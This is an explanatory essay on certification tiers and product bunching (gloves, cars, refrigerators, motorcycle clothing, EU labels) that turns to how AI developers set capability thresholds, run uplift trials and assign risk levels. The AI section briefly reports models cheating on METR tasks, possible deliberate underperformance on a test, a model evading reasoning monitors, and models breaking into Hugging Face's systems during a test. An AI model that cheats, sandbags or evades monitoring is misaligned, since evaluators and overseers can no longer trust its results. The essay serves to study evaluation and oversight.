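If most A4 gloves bunch just above the tier's 1,500-gram minimum, a buyer who assumes a glove is at the minimum will usually be closer to its actual cut resistance than one who guesses the midpoint of the tier. Gloves this close to the minimum may fail a retest, so a careful maker will aim somewhat higher.

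### Cars and refrigerators

The American Gas Guzzler Tax changes in steps of one mile per gallon. A car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon is exempt, while one rated at 22.4 is taxed $1,000. Over a year of driving 12,000 miles, the first car uses about 2.4 gallons less than the second. Fuel-economy labels also have cut points because they round to whole numbers, so 22.5 appears as 23 and 22.4 as 22.

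If carmakers ignored these lines, about as many cars would fall just below them as just above. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that carmakers adjusted their ratings just enough to qualify for the better treatment under both the tax and the labels. A notch is a point where a small change in behaviour causes a sudden change in a tax or subsidy.

Refrigerators offer a stronger test because the threshold for their efficiency label changed. To earn Energy Star, a voluntary American label for efficient products, a refrigerator has to use less electricity than the federal maximum for its size and type. The required margin was 10 per cent until January 2004, then 15 per cent, and then 20 per cent from April 2008. Houde (2022), in *Bunching with the Stars*, used federal and Californian records to compare the full-size models on offer from 2003 to 2011.

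Refrigerator models formed two clusters, one just meeting the federal energy limit and the other just meeting Energy Star. When the government announced a stricter Energy Star requirement, usually a year ahead, makers brought out models to match within that year and dropped the old ones once it took effect. The second cluster moved with the requirement, which technology alone would hardly explain, though it might explain a cluster at 15 per cent below the federal limit. Most manufacturers sold both kinds of refrigerator, so the clusters didn't form because some firms specialised in efficiency and others in low prices.

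The label probably did encourage some improvement, since the share of models at the federal limit tended to fall over time while the share at the Energy Star line tended to rise. But few models went beyond the line unless a new line was coming. Houde (2018) had warned in an earlier working paper, *The Incidence of Coarse Certification*, that a simple label can crowd out the highest quality in this way. Alternatively, makers may have held back better technology so that the regulator wouldn't tighten the requirement. The pattern of models can't separate these explanations.

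The requirement also depended on a refrigerator's volume, freezer position and ice maker, so a large model could earn the label while using more electricity than a small model without the label. Makers also used the label to sell other features. A stainless steel finish appeared on 25 per cent of models that met the 2008 requirement and 9 per cent of models that had never qualified, although steel does little to reduce energy use.

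No one appears to have published a study of bunching in protective equipment. Researchers could look for it by counting how many of the cutting loads on glove certificates fall just above and just below each cut point. In the motorcycle clothing tests that de Rome described, which covered 21 jackets and pairs of trousers, one jacket lasted 4.1 seconds and no other garment was within a second of the 4-second line. The sample is too small to settle much, but the result fits a market in which few makers were trying to pass.

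### Buyers who read the label and buyers who read the number

American appliance shops also display the mandatory EnergyGuide label, which gives each model's estimated running cost, so buyers can consult either that figure or the Energy Star tier. Houde (2014), in *How Consumers Respond to Environmental Certification and the Value of Energy Information*, fitted a model to refrigerator purchases and found three kinds of buyer. Some responded to electricity costs and ignored Energy Star. Others responded to neither. The rest would pay far more for the Energy Star label than the energy savings were worth.

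Buyers valued the energy label at $16 to $75 on average, depending on their income group, or about 1 to 6 per cent of a refrigerator's price. That can be too much when two models fall just either side of the cutoff. Suppose the federal limit for a certain size is 600 kilowatt-hours a year. A model 20 per cent below the limit uses 480 and earns the label, while one 19 per cent below uses 486 and doesn't. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the labelled model saves 90 cents a year, so a buyer who paid $16 extra for it would need almost 18 years to recover the money.

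Compared with a model that only just meets the federal limit, the labelled one saves $18 a year, enough to cover even a $75 premium in just over four years. Bunching makes this second comparison more common in shops, so a buyer who relies on the label will often do reasonably well. But the gap between labelled and unlabelled models varies with the pair being compared.

The change in April 2008 let Houde measure how a refrigerator's price changed when it lost the label but was otherwise the same. At one large retailer, 1,193 of 2,752 models lost their certification. Compared with other models, their list prices fell by about 2 to 6 per cent and the prices customers paid fell by about 1 to 3 per cent, depending on the statistical adjustments.

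These falls were relative, because the prices of the other models rose while those of the decertified models didn't suddenly drop. Houde's explanation is that the stricter threshold made labelled and unlabelled refrigerators less alike, so they competed less and firms could charge more for both. If so, the event changed the prices of the comparison models too, and the estimate mixes the value of the label with a change in competition. When Houde left out the models that had never had the label, the effect on prices paid was mostly too small to distinguish from zero. Two other natural experiments gave premiums in the same range of 1 to 6 per cent, and one of them compared refrigerators that differed only in energy use.

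Appliance buyers can later see energy use on their electricity bills, but a worker who buys an A5 glove instead of an A4 will probably never learn whether the extra protection prevented a cut. No purchase study comparable to Houde's appears to exist for glove levels.

### When coarse grades inform or motivate better

Bunching is a reason for certifiers to publish exact results, but Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) argue in *Coarse Grades* that exact grades can also leave buyers with less information. If certification is voluntary, makers of mediocre products may not seek an exact grade, and buyers then learn nothing about those products.

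In their simplest model, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each maker knows its own product's quality, and buyers pay what they expect the quality to be. Certification costs the maker a fixed amount, say 0.4. If the certificate states exact quality, only makers with products of 0.8 or better apply. Buyers pay 0.4 for uncertified products, which is their average quality. A maker at 0.8 therefore raises its price from 0.4 to 0.8 by certifying, which just covers the cost. A maker at 0.6 would gain only 0.2, so it doesn't apply.

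With a pass mark of 0.5, buyers expect 0.75 from a product that passes and 0.25 from one without a certificate. Passing is worth the difference, 0.5, so the maker at 0.6 applies for a certificate. Harbaugh and Rasmusen also considered an "honours" scheme, which gives exact grades to the best products and a plain pass to those in the middle. The last column of the table uses the same measure as the earlier comparison of tiers.

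| Scheme, with a certification cost of 0.4 | Products that apply | Share of variance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grades | 0.8 and above | 49% |
| Pass/fail at 0.5 | 0.5 and above | 75% |
| Pass from 0.4, exact grades from 0.8 | 0.4 and above | 87% |

The advantage depends on the cost of certification. In this example, exact grades are more informative than pass/fail when it costs less than about 0.31. At a cost of 0.1, exact grades keep over 99 per cent of the variance, and the honours scheme can add almost nothing. The argument no longer applies if a law requires every maker to take part.

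Harbaugh and Rasmusen found the expected pattern in a database of environmental labels. Only 5 of 174 voluntary labels gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory ones gave fine or exact grades. Five mandatory labels is a small sample, and governments may have had other reasons to demand detail. Energy Star, one of their examples of a coarse voluntary label, fits the theory less well than it seems to. Makers already had to measure electricity use for EnergyGuide, and certification cost them almost nothing for most of the programme's history, so a better defence of the label is that it is easy to read.

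The model also treats each product's quality as fixed. It covers which products makers submit for a grade, but not whether they would build better or worse ones in response, and bunching does its harm through those changes in quality. Printing the cutting load only on A9 gloves would amount to an honours scheme.

Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010), in *Grading exams*, found that broad grades often motivate students better than exact scores when students care mainly about their rank in class and their scores depend partly on effort and partly on chance. Suppose a strong student scores about 75 without working and usually about 90 with work, while a weak student scores about 45 without working and 60 with work. If the teacher posts exact scores, the strong student always comes first, so neither gains rank by working.

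Now suppose that 85 earns an A, 55 earns a B and anything lower a C. The strong student has to work for an A, because with a B she might only tie with the weak student. The weak student also has a reason to work, since with a B he will tie with the strong student whenever she has a bad day. According to the abstract of *Grading Exams*, the best absolute scale is always coarse when abilities differ widely. According to an earlier version of the paper, the best scheme also gives fewer A's than there are top students.

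This result depends on competitors caring about rank and little else. A maker who advertises "the highest cut level available" comes close to meeting that condition. A maker who supplies A4 gloves to a firm that only asks for A4 doesn't, because outranking a rival wins no extra orders. The students also can't aim for exactly 85, whereas a refrigerator maker can come very close to the required percentage.

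### Stars for motorcycle clothing

Makers of motorcycle clothing had little reason to design products that just cleared EN 13595's thresholds, because they could avoid certification by not calling their clothing protective. Many riders didn't object, since they feared that if makers had to meet a standard, riders would eventually have to wear the clothing, and thick clothing is uncomfortable in hot weather. Most garments also wore through long before the 4 seconds needed to pass, so the pass mark was too far out of reach to encourage their makers to improve them.

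Australia and New Zealand chose ratings instead. A review for the New South Wales motor accident authority recommended an independent scheme in 2012, and the Motorcycle Clothing Assessment Program, or MotoCAP, published its first results in September 2018. De Rome, who led its development, argued that a pass/fail standard implies that all certified garments perform equally and so gives makers little reason to exceed the minimum. Houde's findings on refrigerators support her argument about makers' incentives.

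MotoCAP doesn't need makers to volunteer their products. Under its July 2024 rules, it tests a tenth of the jackets, trousers and gloves on the market each year (MotoCAP, 2024). A computer picks most of the products at random, and secret buyers purchase each one from at least two shops. Makers have been able to nominate products since July 2024, but nominated products also go through a random draw. The laboratory cuts its samples from finished garments, whereas European certification uses material that the maker supplies. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's theory predicts that a tester will use finer grades when it doesn't need the maker's cooperation, and MotoCAP uses six, from half a star to five stars.

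For jackets and trousers, the stars come from a single score:

protection score = 5 × abrasion + 0.3 × impact + 0.01 × burst strength

The abrasion figure is an average of the seconds to failure on the Cambridge machine, with 60 per cent of the weight on Zones 1 and 2, 25 per cent on Zone 3 and 15 per cent on Zone 4. The impact figure starts from how far the protectors stay below the European Level 1 limits:

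impact = [(35 − average force) + (50 − maximum force)] × S × (0.5 + 0.5M)

Forces are in kilonewtons. S is the share of a standard template that the protector covers, up to 150 per cent, and M is the share it still covers after a tester has pushed it as far out of place as it will go.

Suppose a jacket just meets Level 2 of EN 13595 and has a burst strength score of 1,000. Its protectors just meet Level 2 of their own standard, cover the template exactly and don't move.

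| Part of the score | Test results | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Abrasion | 7 seconds in Zones 1 and 2, 2.5 in Zone 3, 1.5 in Zone 4 | 25.25 |
| Impact | Average 20 kN, maximum 30 kN | 10.5 |
| Burst strength | 1,000 | 10 |
| Total | | 45.75 |

Three stars start at 40 points, four at 52 and five at about 64, so this jacket gets three. Protectors that averaged 10 kN with a maximum of 15 would add 7.5 points and bring it to four stars. Both sets of protectors are Level 2 under the European standard. Protectors that only just met Level 1 would add no points.

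MotoCAP also penalises weak panels on a sliding scale. If 90 per cent of a jacket's high-risk area lasts 8 seconds and a mesh panel over the other 10 per cent lasts 0.4 seconds, the average is 7.2 seconds, but a penalty reduces it to 5.9. The penalty shrinks as the weaker material's time approaches 4 seconds and reaches zero there, so the result doesn't jump at that threshold.

The stars still have cut points, and one rule creates a large step by limiting a garment to two stars if it does very badly on abrasion, impact or burst strength. A jacket with 55 points overall gets two stars if its impact figure is 17.4 and four if it is 17.5, although the change adds only 0.03 points to the total. MotoCAP's *best gear picks for 2024* (2024) recommends at least three stars for the open road, which may give makers a particular reason to reach the 40-point cut-off.

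MotoCAP's early results were useful to shoppers because price was a poor guide to safety. webBikeWorld's *motocap rates eight textile jackets* reported that a $200 DriRider textile jacket and a $659 BMW one each got one star for safety, while ten leather jackets got between two and five. RideApart's *MotoCAP Is Testing How Safe Motorcycle Gloves Really Are* reported that the database had 270 products a little over two years after the scheme began.

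MotoCAP rates breathability separately from safety, because a rider who overheats may ride worse or leave the jacket at home. A single combined score would hide any conflict between the two. RideApart's *Comfort Doesn't Equal Safety In Latest MotoCAP Gear Ratings* describes a batch of sixteen garments in which the more breathable ones often had lower safety ratings. De Rome had found no link between breathability and abrasion resistance in ten earlier suits, so the conflict may depend on which garments are in the sample.

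There is no good evidence yet that the ratings have changed what makers sell or riders buy. De Rome predicted that they would shrink the market for poor clothing. Researchers could test this with the random purchases, since the average result in each year's sample should rise if the market improves. They would have to separate out the nominated products, which makers presumably choose because they expect them to do well, and allow for changes abroad. Most big brands sell internationally, so any improvement in the jackets sold in Australia may be due more to Europe's compulsory certification than to the Australian star ratings.

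### When the top tier fills up

If a scale succeeds in moving products upwards, they eventually cluster near the top and the scale no longer separates them. Energy Star responded to this by raising its single threshold, so some refrigerators lost the label even though they hadn't changed. The European Union's energy label originally graded appliances from A to G. As appliances improved, the EU at first added new tiers above A (A+, A++ and finally A+++).

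At the same time, separate minimum requirements removed the worst products from the market. From July 2012, an ordinary new refrigerator had to be rated at least A+ to be sold. Shoppers saw a seven-grade scale from A+++ to D, but only the top three grades were in use. An A+ sounded excellent although it was the worst grade available. A maker whose refrigerator was already rated A+++ could not earn a higher grade by improving it.

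In March 2021, the EU returned to a plain A to G scale for refrigerators, washing machines, dishwashers and televisions, with lamps following in September. It made the new class A strict enough that hardly any products qualified at first. For refrigerators, the cut points are 41, 51, 64, 80, 100 and 125 on an energy-use index where lower is better. Each is about a quarter higher than the last.

The change required makers to recalculate their ratings and supply new labels, and shops to replace the old labels within weeks. A refrigerator could fall from A+++ to C or D without using any more electricity. The EU had also changed the formula behind the index, so buyers couldn't convert an old class into a new one from the label alone, much as glove buyers couldn't convert their old level 5 into a letter.

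In return, shoppers could tell more refrigerators apart. If models were spread evenly, three tiers in use would preserve 89 per cent of the variance in efficiency, and six would preserve 97 per cent. The empty class at the top probably mattered more, because it again gave makers of the best refrigerators something to aim for. Under EU law, the European Commission must now consider another rescaling when 30 per cent of sales in a product group are in class A, or half are in A and B. The lower end of the scale is already shrinking, because ordinary new refrigerators have had to be in class E or better since March 2024.

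## Turning AI evaluation results into capability levels

A refrigerator's energy class can be calculated from its measured electricity use. AI developers also test their models and assign them to levels, but they need expert judgement to get from test results to a level. This is because a test may measure the share of hacking exercises a model completes, while the level describes the harm someone could do with the model's help.

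### From a test result to a safeguard

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company first runs "early warning evaluations", which test for abilities relevant to a particular scenario, such as an attack on a computer network. Testers give the model software tools and extra computing time, because a determined attacker would do the same. If the results reach an alert threshold, experts study how close the model is to a Critical Capability Level, the company's term for a level of ability that could lead to severe harm.

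The alert threshold gives warning before a model reaches the level, so it works much like a guard band. But the company may reset the threshold if the experts conclude that the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable.

A model that reaches a critical level needs safeguards against theft and misuse. To protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy, Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each kind of danger: 2+ for help with weapons, cyber attacks or manipulation; 3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI research; and 4 for one that could replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities. Safeguards against misuse after release include training the model to refuse some requests and monitoring accounts. Staff then write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, which a governance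 group must accept before release. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Researchers run uplift trials to test whether a model's answers would help a person do something difficult, which benchmarks can't show. One group works with the model and another works without it. The uplift is the first group's average score divided by the second's. An uplift of 1 means the model made no difference, and an uplift of 2 means it doubled the average score.

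### Thresholds in words and in numbers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI removed two lower levels, Low and Medium, that were in an earlier version, and explained that the remaining two correspond to specific commitments. This fits the earlier point that extra tiers don't help someone choosing among a few actions. However, the change also means that outsiders lost a public record of a model's progress towards High.

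*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of the three leading developers' thresholds. The table paraphrases OpenAI's thresholds from April 2025 and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's from April 2026.

| Developer | Level | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyber attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
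| OpenAI | Critical | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the full engineering work without people | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | No threshold |
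| Anthropic | CB-2 | Significantly helps actors such as expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant but not severe harm | No tracked level |
| Google DeepMind | Critical | Helps the same actors enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

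Google DeepMind's weapons levels also cover radiological and nuclear threats. The company added the tracked levels in April 2026. The frameworks may well change again, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its own, but OpenAI was still using the same two levels in November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

Like the body-armour levels, each of these thresholds describes a type of threat, but much less precisely than calibre and speed describe a bullet. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1. It added that the wording of CB-2, read literally, would already cover "many models", so it expected to revise that wording.

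xAI has used numbers instead. Its risk framework of August 2025 allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, including questions about biological weapons. With 200 questions, nine answers would pass and ten would fail. Anyone with the same questions could check the result, but it measures how often the model refuses, not how much it could help someone who got past the refusals. The rate also depends on which questions the company asks and how cleverly its testers phrase them.

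A numerical threshold doesn't help much unless people agree on what to measure. For models that speed up AI research, OpenAI's threshold is a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is twice the normal rate of progress, sustained for a year and plausibly due to AI. Anterola and colleagues point out that both thresholds represent the same amount of extra progress if "several months" means three. Three months at five times the normal rate add 4 × 3 = 12 months of progress, and twelve months at twice the normal rate add 1 × 12 = 12.

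Anterola and colleagues measured progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of the index, the score of its best model rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. That is 43.6 points a year, compared with 16.4 for an earlier pair of its models, so progress was 2.7 times as fast as before. This is well short of five times, and it amounts to about seven months of extra progress instead of twelve. But a full year at that pace would more than meet Anthropic's condition that progress double, and the only remaining question would be whether AI was the cause. The figures are approximate because the researchers read the scores off a chart.

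### How scoring can create a jump

Scoring often discards information before anyone assigns a level. If a task has many steps and the evaluator records only whether the model finished, a model that fails at the last step gets the same result as one that fails at the first.

In the early 2020s, researchers reported abilities that seemed to be absent in small language models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring method had produced many of these jumps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting n steps right in a row is pⁿ. For a task with 32 steps:

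| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

A researcher who counted only completed tasks would see almost no change between 80 and 90 per cent, then a rapid rise. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, the improvement looked smooth. They also produced apparent jumps in the performance of image-recognition models by deliberately scoring them harshly.

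Their argument doesn't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) found that performance on some tasks stays at chance until a model's general error in predicting text falls below a certain value, even when performance is scored continuously. Sometimes only the completed task matters. For example, an attacker who completes 31 of the 32 steps needed to take over a company's network still doesn't control it.

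The UK's AI Security Institute has a test with 32 steps of this kind, in which a model attacks a simulated company network. Anterola and colleagues collected these results for attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens (pieces of text a model reads or writes).

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Attempts that completed all 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
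| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 |

The average number of steps rose between the first two models while the number of completed attacks stayed at zero. The step count therefore gives earlier warning, while the completion rate is a better measure of the danger at that moment. With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time would fail all of them 60 per cent of the time, and ten failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26 per cent. A larger token budget can also turn failures into successes. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, and the researchers found no sign of a plateau.

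Evaluators also have to decide what counts as success. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. A third estimate, 71 hours, presumably leaves those attempts out.

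If a framework drew a line at 40 hours, the same model could fall on either side of it. Counting cheating as failure can understate what a model can do, because the model might have completed some of those tasks without cheating. None of the three figures is a firm estimate. By May 2026, METR's tests contained only a few tasks that the best models couldn't complete, which makes long horizons hard to measure, much as the A9 label can't distinguish between gloves above 6,000 grams.

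### A trial result just below the line

Anthropic's biology trials show how a small difference can decide which side of a threshold a model falls on. Participants wrote laboratory protocols with or without a model's help, and Anthropic had set a threshold of 2 for the uplift in advance. Anterola and colleagues report uplifts of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, with no confidence interval for either. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.

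In a hypothetical trial with ten people in each group and a standard deviation of 40 per cent of the group's average score, the 95 per cent interval for an uplift of 1.97 would run from about 1.4 to 2.8. Without other information, the chance that the true uplift was above 2 would be 47 per cent for the result of 1.97 and 30 per cent for the result of 1.82. The fall for Opus 4.6 could also be due to chance, or the model may have recognised that it was being tested and deliberately performed below its ability.

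A bigger trial would help, but it couldn't settle a case this close, because Anthropic would need nearly 3,800 people in each group to show with 95 per cent confidence that a model measured at 1.97 is really below 2. The alternative is a guard band, which treats results just below the threshold as if they were above it. With ten people per group, a developer who wanted the same confidence would have to treat any result above about 1.5 this way, including those of both models.

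Even a randomised trial can leave the size of an effect very uncertain. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5 per cent of the first group and 7 per cent of the second completed all the core tasks, or roughly four people and five people. With so few completions, this comparison could have revealed only an enormous difference. When the researchers pooled the separate tasks, they estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

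This interval includes both 1, which means no effect, and 2, Anthropic's threshold. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a log scale, there is a 15 per cent chance that the models made novices less successful and a 13 per cent chance that they more than doubled the success rate. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, since one measured written protocols and the other success in the laboratory. A model may improve a written plan much more than a beginner's technique. The newest models in Hong and colleagues' trial also dated from mid-2025, so the result is only weak reassurance about models from late 2026.

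### Assigning a level under doubt

When the evidence is unclear, developers have tended to assign the higher level. In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed CB-1. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology that year, although it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold. It did the same with GPT-5.5 in 2026. Google DeepMind has written this caution into one of its tracked levels, which a model reaches when the company "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control.

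OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through both stages within a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the unfinished model had Critical cyber abilities. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which the model could act through software tools.

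By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to assign the level outright. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark for exploiting known software flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

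The Critical threshold requires such exploits in "many" well-defended critical systems, or new kinds of attack carried out from start to finish. OpenAI described exploits in one browser and one operating system. Experts may reasonably infer that a model able to break into both could break into many others, but that is a judgement rather than a measurement. Astra's perfect benchmark score doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't show how much harder a test the model could have passed.

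On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra with restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities. This required a second judgement, that the safeguards were strong enough. In one test, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra sometimes succeeded when testers pushed it to evade the systems that monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI was relying on that monitoring as one of its safeguards, though it also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security rules.

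Because OpenAI assigned the level early, it applied stricter controls 25 days sooner to a model that turned out to be Critical. Early controls matter because a model can do damage before release. In July 2026, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. Waiting for proof also gives developers a reason to test less thoroughly, since weak tests rarely provide it.

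Caution also has drawbacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring took roughly 20 per cent of the computing used to run the models it covered. The company also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Some of this delay was a response to the Hugging Face incident and would probably have happened anyway. Two days before the release, OpenAI warned users that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including efforts to fix security flaws. Rating a model too high can therefore hinder legitimate users, and it may help attackers.

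Under the rule from the glove-buying example, if missing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as adding unneeded safeguards, a developer should add the safeguards once the probability of danger exceeds 1 per cent. The phrase "cannot rule out" doesn't specify a probability, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI acted at 1 per cent or 30 per cent.

Precautionary ratings also make a level less informative. A High rating in biology covers both models that clearly meet the definition and models that a developer couldn't show fall short of it. As tests become too easy for new models, developers will be able to rule out less, and more models will end up in the same level because there is no harder test. Publishing the reason for the rating, as OpenAI did in August and September, largely solves this.

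### Expected harm in place of a description

A verbal threshold also leaves out how a developer releases a model. The same model could do much more damage if anyone could download it than if a few vetted companies used it under supervision. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose estimating expected harm. For each route by which attackers cause damage, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm = N × P × h

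N is the number of attempts a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. They calculate the yearly harm for each route with and without the AI model, subtract, and add up the differences. They then multiply the total by an exposure factor, s, which equals 1 when anyone can use the model through a public online service. The factor is lower for restricted access and can be higher for open weights, because people can copy an open model and remove its safeguards.

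One of their routes is fraud by email, such as a message that impersonates a supplier and asks for payment. They assume 2 million attempts a year, a 17 per cent success rate and a loss of $250,000 per successful attempt, for a total of $85 billion a year. In a hypothetical case, a new model adds 10 per cent more attempts and raises the success rate to 18 per cent. The harm becomes 2.2 million × 0.18 × $250,000, or $99 billion, so the model adds $14 billion. If restricted access cut exposure to 1 per cent of the level under public release, the model would add $140 million.

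Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year across their ten cyber routes if the public could use it. They compare this yearly total with $1 billion, a figure from a California law that applies it to a single incident. The table gives their central estimate and the effect of changing one assumption at a time. The figures for different baselines, and most of those in the last column, come from scaling theirs proportionally.

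| Assumption | Added harm a year with public access | Exposure that would keep it to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate, with cybercrime costing $500 billion a year without AI | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| Cybercrime costs $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| Cybercrime costs $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 0.7% |
| AI defences cancel half the added harm from low-skill attacks | $43.1 billion | 2.3% |
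| AI defences cancel all the added harm from low-skill attacks | $18.3 billion | 5.5% |

Public access exceeds $1 billion in every row, so on these assumptions the broad conclusion doesn't depend on the exact baseline. The required safeguards do depend on it, since restricted access that reduced exposure to 3 per cent would be adequate in two rows but inadequate in the other three.

The authors acknowledge that they assumed many of their inputs. The total cost of cybercrime comes from a published estimate with a tenfold range, but they chose the number of attempts, success rates and losses for each route to add up to that total. They also assumed the exposure factors and AI's effect on each route, and no one has measured how much identity checks or monitoring reduce exposure in practice. Varying the baseline tests only one of these assumptions. If the model's effect on attackers were a hundredth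 of what they assumed, estimated losses would be under $1 billion even with public access.

About 73 per cent of the central estimate comes from low-skill attacks such as phishing and common malware. Critical thresholds focus on much more sophisticated attacks, so a developer could add a lot of expected harm without approaching Critical. Measuring harm in money also makes a million small frauds equal to one attack on a power grid if the losses match. Many people would want stronger precautions against the power-grid attack. A developer could reflect this by giving very large losses extra weight, as the firm in the earlier example did with its warehouse fire.

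Because of these uncertainties, Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold based on test performance instead of the dollar figure. A model reaches it by completing the 32-step network attack at a rate statistically distinguishable from zero, with the budget and number of attempts fixed beforehand. Expected harm explains why this matters and which kinds of release need scrutiny.

Requiring the lower end of the chosen confidence interval to be above zero does not stop one lucky run from deciding the result, as it is meant to. The interval is Clopper–Pearson, a standard method for success rates, and its lower limit is above zero whenever there is at least one success. For one success in ten, it is 0.25 per cent. The rule therefore requires only one completion, and a model with a true success rate of 5 per cent would cross the line in 40 per cent of ten-attempt tests. Requiring the lower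 limit to exceed some small positive rate would protect against luck, but the committee choosing that rate would have to defend it.

### Why biology has no figure

The same formula gives no useful number for biological weapons, because no one can observe the quantities in it. Cybercrime happens constantly, so researchers can check estimates against police reports, company surveys and simulated attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that Anterola and colleagues treat their modern rate as effectively zero. An expert can estimate a hypothetical group's chance of success, but there are no outcomes to check the estimate against.

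It is also hard to turn a model's test results into a change in P. An attacker would have to succeed at several stages, so the overall probability is the product of the probabilities at each stage:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

The chance of success at each stage assumes success at the stages before it. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a 50 per cent chance of planning an attack correctly and a 1 per cent chance of managing all the practical work that follows. Its overall chance of success is 0.5 per cent. Even a model that made the planning perfect would raise this only to 1 per cent.

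Existing tests mostly cover knowledge and planning, and there is no agreed test of the later practical stages. On one virology test, leading models score about 52 per cent and human experts about 22 per cent. The low probability of success at the practical stages is only partly reassuring. If a stage has two independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19 per cent, so counting only one route understates the danger. Better laboratory automation could also make the practical work easier.

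The research organisation RAND tried to estimate the overall effect directly in a 2024 exercise in which teams planned attacks with or without AI help. It found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. But the models used are now old, and RAND scored each plan as a whole, which didn't show where AI might have helped. Anthropic's own uplift trials come closer to covering the whole process, but other researchers can't repeat them.

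Anterola and colleagues describe what a numerical threshold would need. Experts would estimate the effect of AI at each stage and give a range for each estimate. A computer would then draw a value from each range and combine the values, repeating this thousands of times. The threshold might be met if the chance of success at least doubled in the 90th-percentile case and much of the increase came from the practical stages. This would show how uncertain the experts were, but it wouldn't make their estimates more accurate. For now, a developer deciding how to release a model has to rely on the verbal levels.

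### What levels commit a developer to

The main argument for levels is that a developer defines them before it has a model to sell. OpenAI assessed Astra against the definition of Critical it had published more than sixteen months earlier, so readers could compare its evidence with that wording. A developer can adjust more in an expected-harm estimate. Halving an exposure factor halves the estimated harm, and an outsider would need confidential data on identity checks, break-ins and misuse to challenge the change.

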